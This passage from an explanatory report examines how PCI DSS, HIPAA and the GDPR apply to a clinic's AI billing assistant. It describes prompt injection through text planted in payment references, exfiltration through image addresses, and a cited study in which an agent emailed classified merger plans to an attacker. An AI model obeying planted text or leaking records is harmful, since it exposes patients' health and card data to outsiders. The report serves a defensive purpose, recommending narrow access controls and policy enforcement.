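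| Should validate AI before and throughout deployment | 6, 11 | Repeat the injection tests after every model update |
| Should make AI easy to disable | None | Clerks can go back to the old billing screen |
| Should protect AI against malicious input and malformed output | None | Check payment references going in and scan answers coming out |
| Should give AI its own limited credentials | None | The assistant never borrows an administrator's account |
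| Should consider AI a potential malicious insider | 12 | Rehearse a case in which the assistant emails records to an outsider |
| Should isolate AI and protect each user's data from other users | 1 | Dana's conversation never enters a colleague's context |

Under the remaining six principles, AI may work with protected payment data, inform a human's approval decision, cut off an attack without waiting for approval, summarise material such as logs, produce drafts of documents and software, and interact directly with users. The Council warns that any system open to the public will face "all types of attempted manipulation".

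The advice on sensitive data matters most for the billing assistant. The PCI Security Standards Council says that AI systems have disclosed sensitive information both unprompted and in response to malicious prompts, and that an organisation may not fully control where its data flows. So prevention "starts by limiting the sensitive data provided to the AI system". Filters on prompts and outputs add further protection.

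Thinking of the assistant as a malicious insider is useful because organisations tend to trust software they installed themselves. An insider already has a valid account, so a password check will not stop them. Narrow access, good logs and a quick way to disable the account can limit the damage, and they work just as well when text a stranger wrote in a payment reference causes it.

The Council recommends continued validation because AI systems are "often inherently non-deterministic" and can drift as they take in more input. It does not suggest how many tests to run or what failure rate is acceptable.

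### Can a filter that usually works comply?

The clinic might leave full card numbers in the context and rely on a filter to remove them from answers. PCI DSS gives an organisation two options when it does not meet a requirement as written. If a legitimate technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting the requirement, it may use a compensating control, which an assessor reviews every year. The customised approach needs no such constraint, but the Council expects the alternative to be at least as secure as the original requirement. This approach also takes more documentation, and the Council intends it for organisations with mature risk management, such as a dedicated department, which few clinics have.

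Many of the objectives are also hard to meet because they are absolute. The objective for stored card numbers is that "cleartext PAN cannot be read from storage media". The objective for attacks on custom software is that the software "cannot be exploited", whereas developers following the ordinary requirement need only prevent or mitigate the attacks. A clinic that took the customised approach to prompt injection would therefore have to meet a harder target than one that followed the ordinary requirement.

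No control is perfect, and the standard accepts some that work by detection. Requirement 6.4.2 calls for an automated tool in front of public web applications to detect and prevent attacks, and such tools inevitably miss some attacks. An assessor could reasonably accept a statistical filter for a similar job, as one layer among several.

Replacing an access rule with a filter is harder to justify. Conventional software can meet the display limit with a few lines of code that reliably print only the last four digits. If the model produces 200 answers a day that contain a full card number, a filter that catches 99.9% of them will miss one about every five days. The filter also can't rely on the recognisable format of a card number if the model writes the digits as words or splits them over two answers, which an attacker can ask it to do. Because the filter gives less security than the requirement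 it replaces, an assessor would have good grounds to reject it. The clinic can avoid the argument by having the billing tool return only the last four digits and keeping the filter as a second safeguard.

### Assessors and AI agents

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) lets assessors use AI to review documents and draft reports, but not to decide whether a client complies. Assessors should get the client's consent before putting its data through an AI tool. If the clinic uses AI to monitor its own compliance, the assessor can't rely on the results and has to take independent samples.

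The Council has published less about agents that shop and pay on a person's behalf. The *AI Principles* mention them briefly and suggest giving them payment tokens or single-use card numbers. Malone (2026) published interviews with five companies between 10 July and 11 September in *The AI Exchange*, a series on the Council's blog. None of the blog's other posts from those weeks announced guidance on agents. The comment period on version 4.0.1 ran until 20 July, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, so any resulting changes to the standard are still to come.

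Digital Transactions (2026) reported that EMVCo, a separate body that maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, had issued a framework for agentic payments and set up a task force. The framework describes a technical layer for managing a shopper's intent in a transaction, partly to guard against rogue agents. This layer should help a bank judge whether the shopper wanted the purchase, but PCI DSS still governs the protection of any card number in the agent's context.

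## What does US health privacy law require?

If the billing tool stopped returning card numbers, that would solve much of the clinic's PCI DSS problem, but the model would still receive Byrne's diagnosis, birth date and charges. HIPAA covers all three, and the clinic has to work out for itself how much protection is enough.

### When does HIPAA cover a language model?

HIPAA regulates organisations, so it can cover a model in one product but not in another. When a hospital, an insurer or the Boston clinic uses a model on patients' records, HIPAA applies to that organisation and also to the model's provider, as a business associate. When someone types their own symptoms or blood results into a general chatbot, HIPAA usually doesn't apply, however sensitive the conversation, because the company behind the chatbot isn't working for a hospital or insurer.

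In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of its consumer app where people can connect their medical records, and ChatGPT for Healthcare, which it sells to hospitals. OpenAI offers a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires, for ChatGPT for Healthcare. HIPAA covers the records a hospital puts into that product but not the copy a patient puts into ChatGPT Health. HIPAA also applies to the AI assistant for patients in the app of One Medical, a primary care chain owned by Amazon, because a health care provider offers it, even though it may look like any consumer chatbot.

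The November 2026 amendments to the Privacy Rule will probably send more records to apps that HIPAA does not cover. HHS published them in the Federal Register on 19 November, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Providers and insurers will have 15 calendar days to answer a patient's request for records, half the old limit, with one possible extension of 30 days. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that the amendments also define a "personal health application" as one that the consumer directs and that no HIPAA-regulated organisation manages. A chatbot that collects its users' medical records could fit that definition. Gayed notes that patients will pay nothing to view or download their electronic records through such an app. Byrne could therefore copy her whole file into a chatbot for free. HIPAA would not protect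 that copy, although consumer protection and state privacy laws might.

Staff can break the privacy rules without noticing. If Dana pastes Byrne's bill into her personal chatbot account, the clinic has disclosed PHI to a company it has no business associate agreement with. Paula Stannard, who directs HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), spoke about AI at a conference in April 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026), OCR counted this kind of exposure among the key risks, along with data leakage and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from or uses).

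### Risk analysis

Section 164.308 of the Security Rule requires an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic PHI. To assess the assistant, the clinic would first trace Byrne's record from the database to the application, the provider's servers, the saved conversation and any prompt log. At each point it would list what could go wrong, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. The list would include text planted in a payment reference and searches that return the wrong file. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys the data, so the clinic would have more risks to list for an assistant that can write to the billing database than for one that can only read it.

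Estimating likelihood is the hard part. Clinics have decades of experience with stolen laptops, but the success rate of prompt injection varies so much between products that published figures are of limited help. The rule doesn't prescribe a method of analysis or an acceptable failure rate. The clinic could test its own assistant with a few hundred planted-text attacks, record the results and explain how it reached its estimate.

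The clinic must then reduce the risks to a "reasonable and appropriate level". This standard allows some risk to remain, whereas many of the objectives in PCI DSS are absolute, so a filter that misses one disclosure in a thousand is easier to defend under HIPAA than under the card standard. The clinic still has to compare the filter with the alternatives, though. Rewriting the billing tool to return only the charges would probably cost little and protect more, and a clinic that knew this but still relied on the filter would struggle to show that its choice was reasonable.

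The analysis can also go out of date. The Security Rule requires periodic evaluations, including when an organisation's operations or environment change. Connecting the assistant to the shared drive would be such a change, and the clinic would be wise to treat a new model version the same way.

### Required and addressable safeguards

The Security Rule consists of general standards, many of which come with more detailed "implementation specifications". HHS labels each specification either required or addressable. An organisation must carry out every required specification. For an addressable one, it must assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances, and adopt it if so. If not, it must document its reasons and adopt an equivalent measure if that would be reasonable and appropriate.

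Automatic logoff, which ends a session after a period of inactivity, is addressable. The clinic has no good reason to leave it out of Dana's chat window. But if the assistant also drafts statements overnight, with nobody at a keyboard, logging it off would interrupt the work. The clinic might instead give the overnight job a separate account that can read only that day's charges, and write down why. Encryption is addressable too, but sending records to the model provider without it would be much harder to justify, because encrypted connections are inexpensive and almost universal.

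This table lists the safeguards that matter most for the assistant. Audit controls and authentication are standards with no separate specifications, so every organisation the rule covers must follow them.

| Safeguard | Section (45 CFR) | Status | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(A) | Required | Trace Byrne's record through the assistant and assess how it could leak |
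| Risk management | 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(B) | Required | Fix the weaknesses that the analysis finds |
| Review of system activity | 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) | Required | Someone regularly reads the assistant's logs |
| Access authorisation | 164.308(a)(4)(ii)(B) | Addressable | A policy says who may use the assistant and what it may fetch |
| Unique user identification | 164.312(a)(2)(i) | Required | Dana has her own user name |
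| Emergency access procedure | 164.312(a)(2)(ii) | Required | Clerks can reach records if the assistant or its provider fails |
| Automatic logoff | 164.312(a)(2)(iii) | Addressable | Idle chat sessions end |
| Encryption of stored data | 164.312(a)(2)(iv) | Addressable | Saved conversations are unreadable without a key |
| Audit controls | 164.312(b) | Standard | The system records what the assistant fetched and for whom |
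| Authentication | 164.312(d) | Standard | Dana proves who she is before the assistant fetches anything |
| Encryption in transit | 164.312(e)(2)(ii) | Addressable | Requests to the provider travel over an encrypted connection |

Unique user identification is meant to track what each user does. Combined with audit controls, it creates much the same duty as PCI DSS to attach Dana's identity to each request the assistant makes.

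Authentication means verifying that a person or entity seeking electronic PHI is the one they claim to be. A chat message reading "this is Dr Shah, and it's urgent" does not verify the sender's identity, even if the model treats it as true, and neither does an invented emergency. The clinic sets up the emergency access procedure in advance, with its own safeguards, and a model should not be able to improvise one during a conversation.

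But authentication does little against prompt injection. An assistant redirected by planted text passes every identity check, as a malicious insider would, because Dana has signed in and the request does come from the assistant's account.

### How much of the record may the model see?

The minimum necessary standard in section 164.502(b) limits how much data a request can bring in, even if the request passes every access check. The standard applies twice when Dana asks about Byrne's bill, because her reading of the answer is a use within the clinic and sending the record to an outside model provider is a disclosure.

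According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, an organisation's policies on using PHI must identify which people or classes of people need it for their jobs, which categories of information they need and under what conditions. For routine disclosures, the organisation may follow a standard protocol that limits the data to what that type of disclosure requires. For non-routine disclosures, it must develop criteria and review each one individually.

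This distinction is hard to apply to a general assistant. A tool that always returns two months of charges fits a standard protocol well. If clerks can ask anything and the model chooses what to fetch, a protocol is difficult to write in advance, and reviewing several hundred model requests a day individually is impractical. The clinic could group the questions into types, such as disputed charges or missing payments, and set fixed fields for the tool to return for each type. Questions outside those types would go to a person.

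The clinic could not rely on the model's judgement about how much data it needs. HHS allows an organisation to rely, when reasonable, on a request from another HIPAA-covered organisation, a public official, or a professional on its staff or at a business associate who states that the request is for the minimum necessary. A request generated by a model contains no such statement from a professional. The clinic could not leave the decision to the software's developer either, because under a 2009 statute the organisation disclosing the data decides what the minimum is. A contract would not solve the problem, because under HHS's *Minimum Necessary* guidance a business associate agreement may not authorise uses that would break the Privacy Rule if the clinic made them itself.

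Sending Byrne's whole chart to answer a question about her bill is especially hard to justify. An organisation may use or disclose an entire medical record only if it can specifically justify needing all of it. To use the whole record, it must also state that need explicitly in its policies. The question here concerns the difference between two monthly totals. The chart might contain years of consultation notes, a psychiatric referral and her family's medical history, none of which is needed to compare the totals.

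The application can fetch data in stages, starting with the charges for February and March. Developers may argue for sending more, since a model given only the charges might miss that a doctor ordered an extra blood test because of an earlier result. But the application could retrieve the reason for the test only if the charges show one and Dana asks about it. The standard calls for reasonable efforts, so sending an occasional surplus field would not necessarily break it, though routinely sending the full chart because that is easier to program probably would.

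The exception for treatment is narrower than people often assume. It covers disclosures to a health care provider, or requests by one, for treatment, but not every use within a hospital. A model company is not normally a health care provider, so a hospital whose doctors use a model to summarise charts would rely mainly on its own policies. HHS gives the example of a hospital that lets doctors and nurses see the entire record as needed for treatment. A similar policy could reasonably justify giving the full chart to a tool that summarises it for them. The remaining exceptions, such as those for uses the patient has authorised or other laws require, don't fit Dana's question either.

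Congress also favoured "limited data sets" in the 2009 statute, according to Network for Public Health Law's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (2025). These data sets leave out names, street addresses and other direct identifiers, and organisations may use them only for research, public health and health care operations. If the clinic asked a model to find common causes of billing complaints across a thousand accounts, that would probably count as operations, and a limited data set might be enough. Explaining one patient's bill is payment work, so the clinic would have to use the ordinary minimum necessary test.

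The 2021 proposal that led to the November amendments included another exception to the standard, for coordinating an individual's care. OCR was still considering adjustments to the standard in April 2026, according to Morgan Lewis. The amendments do add permission to disclose PHI to social services agencies and community organisations for care coordination. Neither the proposed exception nor this permission would help the billing assistant, because explaining a bill to a clerk is not care coordination.

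### What has the Office for Civil Rights enforced?

OCR has concentrated on organisations that never did a proper risk analysis. On 23 April 2026 it announced settlements with four organisations after ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* reports that OCR found inadequate risk analysis in every case. The four paid $1,165,000 in total without admitting liability, and agreed to corrective plans that OCR will monitor for two years.

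The payments bore little relation to the number of people affected. An imaging company paid $375,000 after a breach affecting 244,813 people, while an employer's health plan paid $245,000 after one affecting 9,316. Consociate, which administers health plans as a business associate, paid $225,000. OCR could also take action directly against a model provider that is a business associate.

None of these cases involved a language model. The attacks happened in 2020 and 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and OCR took roughly five years to settle the cases. At that pace, if an assistant leaked records in 2026, OCR might not reach a settlement until 2031. That these cases don't involve language models is therefore weak evidence that OCR would tolerate such a leak.

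The corrective plans are more useful to the clinic than the payments because they indicate what OCR would want to see. In Sidley's reading, a defensible risk analysis is based on a current inventory of systems and a map of where the data goes, and it leads to fixes with named owners and deadlines. Consociate's plan also includes vulnerability scans and penetration tests. If the clinic wrote its analysis in 2022 and added the assistant in 2026 without updating it, the inventory would not be current.

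Stannard said in April that organisations should apply the Security Rule to AI as they would to any other technology. She also said OCR would extend its enforcement initiative to organisations without a detailed risk management plan. A clinic that listed prompt injection in its risk analysis but did nothing about it could therefore also face enforcement.

### The proposed Security Rule

HHS has proposed making the expectations about AI more explicit. In January 2025 it published *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), which proposes the largest revision of the rule in more than a decade. Organisations would have to keep a written inventory of their technology and a map of how electronic PHI moves through it. In the explanation accompanying the proposal, HHS said it would expect the inventory to include AI software that handles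 or interacts with electronic PHI. It would also expect a risk analysis to consider how much of that data an AI tool can access, who receives the data and who receives the output. For the billing assistant, the list of recipients would have to include any outsider who might receive the output because of a planted instruction.

The proposal would also make nearly all specifications mandatory, ending the distinction between required and addressable safeguards. HHS was concerned that some organisations were treating addressable safeguards as optional. Organisations would have to use encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), with limited exceptions, and audit their own compliance every year. OCR estimated the cost at more than $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four.

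The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Some supported stronger security, while others objected to the cost, particularly for small and rural providers. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) describes opposition from a coalition of more than 100 health care organisations. It also describes pressure for stronger security rules since the 2024 ransomware attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare, which caused the largest health data breach in US history.

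The proposal is not yet law. The federal government's 2026 regulatory agenda lists it as a "long-term action" with a projected date of July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that this date is only a planning estimate, and HHS has not publicly explained the delay. Web pages that describe the overhaul as final in 2026 are wrong, and some readers may have confused it with the Privacy Rule amendments, which HHS finalised that year. Alston & Bird think a final rule in some form remains likely. Davis Wright Tremaine expect HHS to keep only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones.

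The proposed rule would give organisations 240 days from publication to comply, so a final rule issued in July 2027 would take full effect around March 2028. The clinic should examine its assistant before then, because the existing duty to analyse risks covers any system that handles electronic PHI.

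## What do the GDPR and similar privacy laws require?

The GDPR also covers Byrne's record, and the clinic is the controller. A company based in the EU can often deal with one lead authority, but the clinic has no office there, so it must answer to the authority in each EU country where it has patients. For Byrne, who lives in Galway, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Guidance from other national authorities does not bind the Irish one, but they all apply the same regulation, and several have written at length about language models.

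### What have regulators published?

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), which the EDPB commissioned from an outside expert, sets out a method for assessing privacy risks in language models and applies it to a customer service chatbot. Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, which publish joint positions as the DSK, covered retrieval in *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025).

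Three newer documents cover AI agents, systems in which a model plans its own steps and calls tools, as the billing assistant does on a small scale. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published *Tech Futures*, the Spanish authority (AEPD) published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), and the French authority (CNIL) and France's AI and digital council (CIANum) published *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026). None of the five documents is binding law.

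| Source | Date | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barberá | April 2025 | Expert report, not necessarily the EDPB's position | Risk assessment for language models |
| DSK | October 2025 | Joint guidance | Retrieval |
| ICO | January 2026 | Early thinking, not guidance | Agents |
| AEPD | February 2026 | Guidance, version 1.1 | Agents |
| CNIL and CIANum | July 2026 | Exploratory note | Agents |

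The ICO has so far offered the least practical help. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO expressly declined to call its report "guidance", and Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) adds that detailed advice on specific safeguards was beyond the report's scope. On 29 May, the ICO (2026) promised an AI code of practice and dedicated guidance on agents in 2026/27. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, so if the clinic also took patients in Belfast, it might reasonably borrow from the AEPD's list of dozens of measures.

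Authorities also disagree about whether the law needs to change. CNIL and CIANum think agents put the GDPR's principles under strain, but still consider them sound and mainly want clearer guidance on applying them. In the DSK's resolution of 12 December 2025, *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), the German authorities went further and saw a need for new data protection rules on developing, training and operating AI. For now, the clinic has to comply with the GDPR as it stands.

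### Purpose, quantity and time (Article 5)

Article 5 contains the principles behind most of the other duties. Under purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. The clinic holds Byrne's charges so that it can bill her, and Dana's question fits that purpose. But if a manager asked the same assistant which patients' bills suggest they might pay for a sleep study, the tool would fetch the same fields for marketing rather than billing.

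The old billing program had no button for that, so its design more or less limited it to its purpose. A general assistant will try to answer either question. CNIL and CIANum describe this as a general difficulty with agents, because it is hard to say exactly what processing a system built for many tasks carries out. The AEPD is also concerned that when an agent uses one shared memory for several purposes, data from one can turn up in another. The clinic could give the billing assistant its own account, tools and memory, and build the tools so that they can't search across patients.

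The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Unlike HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, it has no exception for treatment or for disclosures to the patient. Even if a hospital's HIPAA policy allowed a summarising tool to use the full chart, the hospital would still have to determine which parts of an Irish patient's chart the summary needs. Because the data must also be adequate, giving an assistant too little data to explain a bill correctly would not meet the requirement either.

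To illustrate minimisation, the AEPD describes an agent that has to find out whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The agent could download the list, including everyone else's details, or ask the organiser about that one name. The AEPD wants organisations to apply the principle to each operation as well as to the task as a whole. An agent needs the recipient's name to send an email but not to check its grammar, and it has no reason to analyse the text when sending it. Similarly, the clinic's application needs an identifier to find Byrne's charges, but the model can compare the two monthly totals without it.

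For retrieval, the DSK says an organisation has to remove or anonymise any personal data the system doesn't need when it prepares documents for the search index. Access control doesn't replace this step, so the manager's notes on a colleague's sick leave don't belong in an index for billing questions, even if only the manager could retrieve them. Cleaning ten years of correspondence would be expensive, so the clinic might do better to index a small set of billing policies and leave out the shared drive.

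Storage limitation means keeping identifiable data no longer than the purpose requires. CNIL and CIANum distinguish an agent's context, which they say the system deletes at the end of a task, from its memory, which lasts. Someone who deletes a sensitive file from a folder they share with an agent may not be able to tell whether the agent's memories still contain the file's contents. At the clinic, deleting an entry from the billing database would leave copies in Dana's saved conversations and the prompt log. CNIL and CIANum suggest limiting the size of memories and making entries expire automatically. The AEPD also lists turning off stored memory as an option.

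Under Article 5(2), the clinic must be able to demonstrate that it complies with all these principles. French and Spanish advice differs on how much detail it should record to do so. CNIL and CIANum would like users to be able to see, for every task, which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, and in what order. The AEPD also wants traceability, but warns that detailed logs can become profiles of the employees who use the system, and recommends recording only what is essential. The clinic could log who asked, which patient's record the tool opened and which fields it returned, but not the values in those fields.

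### Health data (Article 9)

Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and the clinic also needs a legal basis under Article 6, as it would for any personal data. The most likely exception covers processing necessary to provide care or to manage health care services, which plausibly includes billing. It applies only if the people responsible owe a duty of professional secrecy.

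The word "necessary" makes minimisation more important. If the application puts Byrne's psychiatric referral into the context to answer a question about blood test charges, the clinic has used more data than the purpose requires, and it probably has no exception that lets it process the referral for that purpose. Article 9 would still cover the bill if the clinic removed the diagnosis field. In *Lindenapotheke* (October 2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription, and an itemised list of someone's medical tests reveals at least as much.

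A model can also create health data by deducing it, which is what the EDPB means by "inference". For example, Dana might get an answer from the model that Byrne is probably pregnant, based on a scan and two blood tests. The clinic would then hold a sensitive statement that no doctor made and that may be false. The AEPD lists such deductions among the ways an agent can breach Article 9 and the duty to keep data accurate.

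### Design and default settings (Article 25)

Article 25 requires the clinic to build data protection into the assistant, both when deciding how to process the data and while running the system. By default, the assistant may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it.

This duty falls on the controller. The GDPR's preamble only encourages software makers to design products that help controllers comply. If the clinic buys an assistant that has memory switched on and every shared folder indexed by default, the clinic must change those settings. If it can't, the AEPD's advice implies that it should pick a different product, because choosing an agent is a design decision.

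In slides summarising its questions and answers on generative AI, the French data protection authority (CNIL, 2024) advised organisations to start from a concrete need. It ranked a local system first, then a dedicated server, with a provider's API or a public service last. The DSK's retrieval guidance mostly assumes that the controller runs the whole system on its own premises. The clinic's assistant sends each request to an outside provider, so it falls into CNIL's last category. A local model would remove the provider's copy of Byrne's bill, but it would not protect against text planted in a payment reference, and a local model that a small clinic can afford to run may be more vulnerable to it.

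The AEPD is more optimistic than the French about what agents can do for privacy. It suggests, for example, letting an agent use sensitive data so that no employee has to see it. The assistant could tell Dana that the March bill includes a test her doctor ordered, without showing her the diagnosis. But the diagnosis would then be in the assistant's context, where an outsider might steal it through prompt injection. The suggestion therefore works best where outsiders can't put text in front of the agent.

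### What security is appropriate? (Article 32)

Article 32 of the GDPR requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". The organisation weighs the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm. The article gives encryption, pseudonymisation and regular testing as examples of measures.

Prompt injection is hard to fit into this scheme because specialists have known about the weakness for years, but nobody can fully remove it. CNIL and CIANum acknowledge that no method of detecting and filtering misuse is infallible. The AEPD tells organisations to assume that complex systems will fail and to design them so that failures do little damage.

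In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (December 2023), a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that unauthorised access by outsiders does not in itself prove that the security was inappropriate. It therefore rejected something close to an argument Byrne's lawyer might make, that it is never appropriate to put health data into a system with a known vulnerability. Courts have to examine the actual measures, and the controller has to prove that they were adequate. The clinic might argue that picking the most resistant model available is all the law requires, since nobody can do better.

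The clinic's argument fails for a different reason. Article 32 covers the security of the processing as a whole, and the model is only one part of it. There may be no reliable way to stop a model from following planted text, but database permissions are cheap and well understood. Suppose the clinic has 5,000 patients and one injection succeeds each year. If the assistant's account can read every full record, the attacker might get all 5,000. If the tool accepts only the patient whose account Dana has open and returns two months of charges, the attacker gets only those charges, even though the model is just as likely to follow the planted text. As under HIPAA, the broader tool is hard to defend when the narrower one is cheap to build.

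When an organisation can't remove a weakness, whether its security is appropriate depends largely on what an attacker could gain by exploiting it. The AEPD recommends a related test, the "Rule of 2", which began as a rule for browser software. Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of three things: process unchecked input, access sensitive information, or take actions automatically.

The billing assistant already does two of these things, because it reads payment references written by outsiders and patients' records. Under the rule, a person must approve any action that has an effect inside or outside the clinic. The assistant could draft a letter to a patient but not send it. The clinic would also have to define "action" broadly, because displaying an answer can be enough to send data out. The AEPD describes attacks in which the agent tries to load an image from the attacker's server,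 with the stolen data in the image's address. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity, and an agent that follows it can still collect far too much data.

CNIL and CIANum likewise recommend human approval for critical actions, and suggest ranking the actions available on each connected service by risk. They also note that filters can run every time an agent calls a model, not only on the user's first request. At the clinic, such a filter could check the planted text, which arrives with the tool's result rather than in Dana's question. Human approval has limits, since a clerk who approves 200 letters a day will not read them all closely. The AEPD also warns that people come to trust automated systems too readily, and that organisations are tempted to blame the supervisor for design faults.

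### Impact assessments (Article 35)

An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to address them.

The AEPD says that using an agent does not automatically require an impact assessment, because that depends on the task and the type of agent. The billing assistant fairly clearly needs one. Under 2017 guidelines that the EDPB later endorsed, processing usually needs an assessment if it has two of nine warning signs. The assistant has at least three, because it uses new technology to handle sensitive data about patients, whom the guidelines count as vulnerable. Barberá recommends an assessment even where the law doesn't require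 one.

Barberá shows what a risk assessment might look like, using the example of a kitchen equipment company that wants a chatbot to recognise customers and answer their questions using its customer database and retrieval. She identifies eight risks, including a data breach, excessive collection and unlimited storage. She scores each from 1 to 4 for probability and for severity, using invented scores to demonstrate the method. The probability scores average between 2 and 2.28, which counts as "low". Severity is "significant" for every risk because the highest score on certain criteria, rather than the average, sets the level. Together, these ratings make all eight risks high.

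The company then limits retrieval to approved data, cleans user input, filters answers, restricts logs and sets deletion periods. These safeguards reduce the severity to "limited", but they reduce the overall risk only to medium, which Barberá describes as "not yet acceptable". The company could strengthen its controls further, monitor the system and prepare for incidents, or document why it accepts the remaining risk.

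One of the company's acceptance criteria rules out any risk that could result in a violation of data protection law. Taken literally, no chatbot with access to customer records could meet that criterion, and Article 32 of the GDPR doesn't require it.

The scoring grid is more useful to the clinic. It rates any harm of "very significant" severity as a very high risk, even if the probability is "unlikely". Suppose the clinic's assessors give the disclosure of a psychiatric referral that severity. Keeping the referral out of the assistant's context would lower the rating, but a better filter would not, because it would only make disclosure less likely. This is partly because the grid is coarse, and at that severity it would rate a one-in-a-billion risk the same as a daily one. Still, the grid and Article 32 both give the clinic a reason to limit what the assistant could disclose. If the clinic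 still found a high risk after all its safeguards, Article 36 would require it to consult the data protection authority before going live.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

Regulators have argued about whether a model's parameters are personal data, separately from anything in its context. If the parameters are personal data, people might have the right to see, correct or erase what the model holds about them. The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model, because truly anonymised data falls outside EU data protection law, as the EDPB's *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* explains.

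In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that storing a language model is not processing personal data. It reasoned that the parameters represent fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, and contain no information about identifiable people. The EDPB took a different view that December in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract that data from it, or obtain it through queries, is insignificant, considering all means reasonably likely to be used. Authorities have to decide this case by case. CNIL agrees that language models may contain personal data, according to *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*. California's AB 1008, in force since 1 January 2025, similarly provides that personal information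 can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

The EDPB's test seems better because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, and a person whose address appears in an answer will not care that the model stored it as statistics. But Hamburg is right that most of what a model learns is not about any particular person.

Little of this matters for a context leak. Byrne's bill is readable text about a named woman both when it enters the context and when it leaves, and Hamburg also accepts that the GDPR covers a system's inputs and outputs. Reading the bill doesn't change the model. The DSK makes this point about retrieval and adds that an organisation can easily update or delete data in its document store, but not information a model has learned. The clinic can therefore correct Byrne's record without changing the model.

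The dispute would affect the clinic if it trained a model on patients' records, because every copy of that model might then count as health data. It also matters somewhat when choosing a provider, because the EDPB expects an organisation that deploys someone else's model to make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully. The DSK notes that adding retrieval does not make an unlawfully trained model lawful.

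### How does California compare?

The California Consumer Privacy Act has a minimisation rule much like the GDPR's. Since 1 January 2023, a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purpose. Regulations in force since 1 January 2026 also require a risk assessment before a business starts certain activities, including most processing of sensitive personal information. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess activities already under way, and the first reports to the state's privacy agency are due by 1 April 2028. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally submits its assessment only if the authority asks for it or a high risk remains. California's law is also narrower than the GDPR, because it applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds and exempts health information that HIPAA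 protects. If Byrne lived in San Diego, her bill would still be exempt, but if she copied her records into a consumer chatbot, California's rules could cover the company behind it where HIPAA does not.

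## Can access rights be enforced on a language model?

Under all three sets of rules, a billing tool that returns little data is preferable to an instruction telling the model not to disclose data. The model may not follow an instruction in its prompt, whereas an access control gives the same result whatever the model outputs.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, compared a prompt forbidding disclosure of classified files with a separate program that checks each action against fixed rules. They gave an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small older model, a set of classified files and an email tool, then asked it to summarise an outside document and email the summary. The document contained planted text posing as a compliance audit and asking for top-secret merger plans. With only the prompt, the agent sent the plans to the attacker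 in all five trials. With the checking program, it never sent them, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials are few, and newer models would probably resist this attack better, but the checking program works even if the model doesn't resist.

Suppose the clinic opens its assistant to patients, with a system prompt that says never to reveal another patient's data. The billing tool accepts any patient number. If Byrne persuades the model to request someone else's number, the database returns that bill, and only the instruction stops the model from showing it to her. In a safer design, the tool has no field for a patient number. The application takes Byrne's identity from her sign-in and adds it to the query, so only her bills reach the model, whatever it requests. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) used the same technique for email in a test environment,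 where the server sets the sender and the model has no field to change it.

Dana's case is harder because her job lets her open any patient's bill. The application could limit the tool to the account open on her screen, but then it couldn't answer questions that compare patients.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call the underlying weakness the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights acts for someone with narrow ones. The assistant's account can read every bill. If a stranger with no right to read any bill types a payment reference that leads the model to request one, the database receives a valid request from an authorised account and grants it.

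In conventional software, the usual fix is to send the requester's identity with each request, so that the database can check that person's rights. This works for Dana, whose identity the application knows, but not for the stranger, because the context mixes text from staff, patients and insurers, and no program can reliably tell whose words produced a given output.

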